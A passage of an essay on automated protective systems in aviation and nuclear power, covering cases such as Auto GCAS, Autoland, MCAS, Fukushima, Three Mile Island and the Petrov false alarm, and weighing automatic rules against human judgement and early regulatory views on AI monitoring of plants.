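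The system waits until the last moment to pull the aircraft up because pilots often fly low on purpose and will want to switch it off if it intervenes needlessly. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above preventing collisions.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the automatic avoidance system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had actually saved at least 13 airmen and 12 aircraft since it entered service in 2014, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures.

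Even this count depends on judgement, because nobody can rerun a flight without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's version with three rescues, while Lockheed Martin is certain of only one. The two pilots in Nevada woke during the pull-up and helped complete it. Still, several pilots were unconscious when the system acted, so it would be hard to argue that a human supervisor should have been in charge.

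The system depends on its map and on an accurate aircraft position, so it cannot avoid a mast built since the map was made.

### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland is for aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It chooses an airport, flies there, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes its first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the aircraft began an automatic descent. The Air Current explains that Autoland takes over if this descent mode stays on long enough. Autoland landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

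It also repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were conscious. The rule treated prolonged low cabin pressure as a sign that the crew had passed out, and apparently did not cover a crew that was awake and chose not to intervene. The mistake did little harm, because landing at a suitable airport was a sensible response either way. Controllers cleared the runway and kept other aircraft waiting.

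The operator later said that the pilots had left Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. They also couldn't keep some of Autoland's functions on and do the rest themselves. Because they monitored the system and were ready to take over, the flight was a success for supervised automation, but it is weaker evidence of how Autoland would perform with nobody able to supervise.

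*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this was still the only recorded emergency use as of October. One success in one attempt shows that the system can work, but a system that worked only half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result.

### Shutting down a reactor

Automatic reactor shutdown, or a "trip", has a much longer history. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. Sensors measure quantities such as power, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, often with four separate channels for each. If two of the four show a reading past its limit, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, which stops the chain reaction. A power cut also releases the rods.

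In August 2025 a swarm of jellyfish clogged the filters of the cooling-water pumps at the Gravelines nuclear plant in northern France, and four reactors shut down automatically. The shutdowns did not depend on identifying jellyfish as the cause.

Shutdown systems have failed too. In February 1983 a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, received a correct automatic trip signal, but both of its breakers stayed closed. An operator shut it down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the same poorly maintained part had stuck in both breakers. They also found that this had happened three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual button so quickly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to add protective equipment that did not depend on the ordinary trip system. A study for the NRC covering 1984 to 1995 estimated that the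 trip system in Westinghouse reactors would fail about twice in 100,000 demands.

That is hard to reconcile with Thompson's claim that reactors can never have reliable automatic safety control. If the claim covers trips, it was already wrong when the essay appeared.

A trip rule's task is simple in some respects, because it needs only a few measurements and the same action is right after almost any fault. One exception was at Chernobyl in 1986. The control rods had graphite sections below the absorbing part, so in the unusual state the reactor had reached, inserting them at first increased its power.

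Thompson's argument is much stronger when applied to managing a whole accident. Someone has to work out where the water is going, which gauge readings to trust, and whether to release radioactive steam to save the containment building. A trip system makes none of these decisions, and the right ones depend on what has broken.

### Waiting for signs of a landing

Some protective rules stop equipment from working at the wrong moment. After landing, an airliner slows partly by raising spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, and using thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Using them in flight can be fatal. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people aboard died.

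The Airbus A320 blocked its thrust reversers and spoilers until its computers detected signs that it was on the ground. The reversers worked only when the aircraft's weight compressed both main landing-gear legs. The spoilers worked under the same condition or when wheels on both sides were turning at more than 72 knots. The designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon meet one of these conditions.

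On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw in rain. The crew expected a crosswind and sudden changes in wind speed, so they flew about 20 knots faster than normal and banked into the wind. But the wind had shifted behind them, which further increased their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and slid on the water without spinning up. The left landing gear touched down nine seconds later, after another 750 metres. Only then did the spoilers and reversers start to work, and the wheel brakes took several seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people aboard died.

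The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but also said that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's ability to brake. Airline pilots are familiar with rain, fast approaches and touchdowns on one side first, but the combination was new. A looser rule would have started the braking sooner, but it would also have been easier to trigger by mistake in the air.

### One faulty sensor

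The Boeing 737 MAX had large engines that sat further forward than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to lower the nose whenever the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not check its reading against the other. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds.

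On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Once the pilots had retracted the flaps, the automated flight-control system MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The captain raised the nose and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times, before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

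On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off. After MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots cut the electrical power to the tailplane, as Boeing now advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tailplane by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

Sensors fail regularly, and in both 737 MAX accidents the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, so the software could have detected the fault by comparing them. Boeing's revised version does this and switches MCAS off when the two differ too much. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate wrongly, but its analysts underestimated the danger, partly because they expected too much of the pilots. The accidents are therefore poor evidence that computers cannot handle the unforeseen.

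### The wave at Fukushima

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the protective rules worked for the first 50 minutes. They required the plant to shut down when the ground shook hard, start diesel generators if it lost power from the grid, and use them to run the cooling pumps. The last two steps depended on the generators and their electrical equipment staying dry. The operator, TEPCO, had assessed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

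On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the coast. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, the grid failed, and the emergency generators started. Then a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps and disabled every generator serving those three reactors, as well as many of the batteries that powered valves and instruments.

An hour after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 1 percent of its full heat. For the second reactor, that was about 25 megawatts, enough to boil away 11 litres of water every second. Over the next few days all three cores melted.

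A safety rule probably disabled one of the backups. The first reactor had condensers that could cool it without pumps. Their pipes ran outside the containment building, so a circuit closed the valves if it detected a broken pipe or lost power. The flood cut the power, and investigators concluded that the valves had probably closed. For hours, senior staff believed that the condensers were still working. Closing the valves is safe if a pipe has burst, but not if the condensers are the only cooling left.

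The wave that hit Fukushima Daiichi was outside the range the plant had experienced, but a 2008 study for TEPCO had calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, and the company had not acted on it. The Japanese parliament's investigators called the disaster man-made. At Fukushima Daini, another flooded plant 12 kilometres away, one power line from the grid survived. Workers laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to bring power to the pumps, and all four reactors cooled down safely.

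### Crews and operators who had to think again

In other cases the outcome depended on whether people revised their first understanding of the situation. On 4 November 2010 an engine disc burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard, a few minutes after it left Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines. The computers produced dozens of fault messages, each with a procedure, and the crew took about 50 minutes to work through them.

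The crew decided not to follow one message's instruction to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft, because they could not tell which pipes were intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described giving up on the list of what had failed and asking what still worked. The software for calculating landing distance produced no result at first. Because the runway was dry, the crew removed the wet-runway settings, and the software then predicted that they would stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled at low speed, then landed, and nobody was hurt.

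Five pilots were in the cockpit that day instead of the usual three, and the aircraft could stay in the air while they talked. The flight-control computers also helped by keeping the damaged aircraft stable throughout. Each message correctly described a single fault, but the combination was new, and the procedures did not account for one another.

The crew of Air France Flight 447 had far less time. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a simpler mode without stall protection. The correct response was to hold the nose and engine power steady until the readings returned about a minute later. Instead, a co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea. All 228 people aboard died, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

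A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The warning then became misleading. The software ignored the angle-of-attack sensors when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because they are unreliable at such low speeds, so the warning stopped. The designers had not allowed for an airliner falling with its nose so high that the measured speed dropped below that limit. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the measured speed rose, the sensor data became valid and the warning came back, as though lowering the nose had been a mistake. The French investigators thought this might have confused the crew.

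At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators had hours to respond. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor tripped automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and let coolant escape. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

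Emergency pumps started automatically after two minutes. The operators soon cut back the flow, because a gauge showed the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, filling with water, and they had been trained never to let it fill. Normally a high level in the tank meant that the reactor had plenty of water too. But with a leak at the top of the tank, water rose there while the core ran dry. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on.

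The event had a precedent in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there realised what had happened after about 20 minutes, but the makers did not clearly warn other plants. At Three Mile Island the automatic system responded correctly and its supervisors overrode it, so human supervision, which is Thompson's remedy, made the accident worse.

### False missile warnings

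Borning describes two NORAD false alarms that, unlike the Thule moonrise alarm, were not caused by an unexpected object. On 9 November 1979 somebody ran a test tape, which simulated an attack, on a computer with a live connection to the warning system, and ten fighters took off during the six-minute alert. On 3 June 1980 a chip failed in a machine that passed warnings to other command posts. The routine test messages had the same form as attack messages, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip replaced the zero with random digits.

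About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines. Officers then made a comparison that a program could also have made. They found that NORAD's own screens showed no attack, and that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts. They cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds.

Borning thought that the United States had not come close to launching its missiles, because the procedures left enough time for human judgement and required confirmation by a separate system. In a crisis, however, officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning. During the Suez crisis in 1956, American commanders received four reports of hostile activity in one night, all mistaken or harmless. One was a report of unidentified jets over Turkey, which turned out to be a flock of swans.

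In 1987 Borning could not find out whether the Soviet Union had had similar failures, but we now know of a serious one. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told the commanders that it was a false alarm, because a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had confirmed nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. This kind of event was new to a system that could represent only bright spots and launches, and Petrov dealt with it using information from outside the satellite data.

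The story depends heavily on interviews that Petrov gave from the 1990s onwards, and no full official investigation is public. Petrov admitted he had been unsure. More senior officers would have made any decision to launch, so it goes too far to say that Petrov alone prevented a war. But it is worrying that whoever happened to be on duty had to judge within minutes whether the warning was real.

### What accident reports leave out

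A protective rule that prevented 990 crashes and caused 10 would leave investigators with ten accidents to explain, and so would a rule that prevented 10 and caused 10. The reports on the two rules might be equally damning, because prevented crashes appear in the records as ordinary flights. Case reports are good evidence of how a system can fail, but not of how often it fails or whether it prevents more deaths than it causes.

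Accident records also leave out human successes. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the tailplane and flew on to Jakarta. Few people would have heard of that flight if the next one had landed safely.

Airbus's accident statistics show that jets with automatic protection against stalls and other extreme manoeuvres have had far fewer fatal losses of control per flight than the generation before them. Airbus has an interest in this result, and the newer jets differ in other ways too, but it suggests that accidents like Air France 447 are a misleading guide to the overall effect of such protection. There is no public figure for how often Auto GCAS activates needlessly. A similar figure for missile warning would be of little use, because no country with a warning system has yet come under nuclear missile attack, so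 there are no real warnings to compare with the false ones.

### Planning with an incomplete list

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to measure their rate reliably, so they start with a design basis, a list of accidents and natural events that a plant must withstand, such as the largest expected earthquake or a break in the biggest coolant pipe. The tsunami that hit Fukushima was larger than the one in the plant's design basis.

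Defence in depth is meant to limit the damage when the list of design-basis accidents is wrong. Designers try to prevent faults, catch those that occur, control the accidents on that list, contain a worse accident if the core is damaged, and protect the people nearby. Several physical barriers stand between the fuel and the public, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the containment building. Each layer should work even if the earlier ones have failed for a reason nobody expected.

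The layers help much less if one cause can defeat several of them. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. But if one failure in 20 comes from something that stops both generators, such as bad fuel, the chance of losing both is about

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

or 1 in 1,700. Adding a third generator of the same type would not help with bad fuel. Engineers therefore want diverse backups, such as a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam.

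In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts combine such numbers for thousands of possible sequences. If the plant loses grid power once in 20 years, it will lose both grid and generators about once in 34,000 years. The estimated frequency of core damage is the total over all the sequences, but it includes only those that somebody has listed.

The NRC's guidance separates uncertainty about the numbers and the models from uncertainty about completeness, which includes contributors to risk that nobody has thought of. Analysts can't calculate how much these add, so the guidance relies on defence in depth and safety margins to cover them. This unknown amount is the value of c that decision theory also leaves unspecified.

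By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Risk assessments commonly estimated one core-damage accident per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. If the true rate had been one per 20,000, we would expect 0.7 accidents over that period, and the chance of three or more would be about 4 percent. The estimates were therefore probably too optimistic for the reactors of that period as a group. The comparison is crude, though, because it mixes very different designs, and analysts had never assessed many of the older plants in this way.

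### Pumps for causes nobody specifies

After Fukushima, regulators raised the requirements for floods and earthquakes, which plants were already designed to withstand. In March 2012 the NRC also ordered every American plant to prepare for a severe external event beyond its design basis. Each plant must be able to keep its fuel cool and its containment intact if every reactor on the site loses all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. The order doesn't require operators to predict what would cause these losses.

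The industry's response, called FLEX, has three stages. The plant first uses batteries and other installed equipment to cool the reactor. Workers then bring portable pumps, generators and hoses from protected stores and attach them to prepared connections. Finally, two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, send more equipment, which is meant to arrive within 24 hours.

FLEX is about as close as engineers have come to a practical catch-all. A portable pump is useful after a tsunami, a sabotaged switchboard or something nobody has imagined, as long as the harm comes through lost cooling. It would not have prevented the power surge at Chernobyl. Portable equipment may also have to arrive very quickly. In the first reactor at Fukushima, the water had probably fallen to the top of the fuel within about three hours of the tsunami. Automatic shutdown protects the plant in the first seconds, but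 the plan for emergencies not specified in advance relies mostly on people, who have to find the equipment, decide where to connect it and perhaps work in the dark among debris.

### Regulators and AI in the control room

Nuclear regulators have not ruled out AI, and they do not yet seem to have special rules for it. The Canadian, British and American regulators published joint principles for developers and plant operators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) but stated that these were neither requirements nor guidance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the principles cover how to manage AI based on what would happen if it failed and how autonomous it is. A program that drafts maintenance notes would then need much less scrutiny than one that moves control rods.

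The NRC has also checked its existing rules. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), an NRC official says that the regulations are flexible enough to adapt to AI, but that verifying whether people can explain its outputs is harder. The NRC's review of its guidance listed eight possible gaps, including software for critical applications and "implied manual actions", where the guidance assumes a person will act. Another gap concerns air and radiation levels in the control room. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guidance on these levels might need to focus on protecting equipment instead of staff if a plant ran itself.

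Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, but now "even regulators embrace the technology". In September 2026 the NRC held a public workshop on progress in regulating AI across the industry. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a preparatory exercise in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through an imagined use of AI to monitor a plant in real time.

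Monitoring is a cautious place to start with AI, because the ordinary trip system can still shut the reactor down if the AI is wrong. But a confident, mistaken diagnosis could mislead operators as badly as the gauge did at Three Mile Island.
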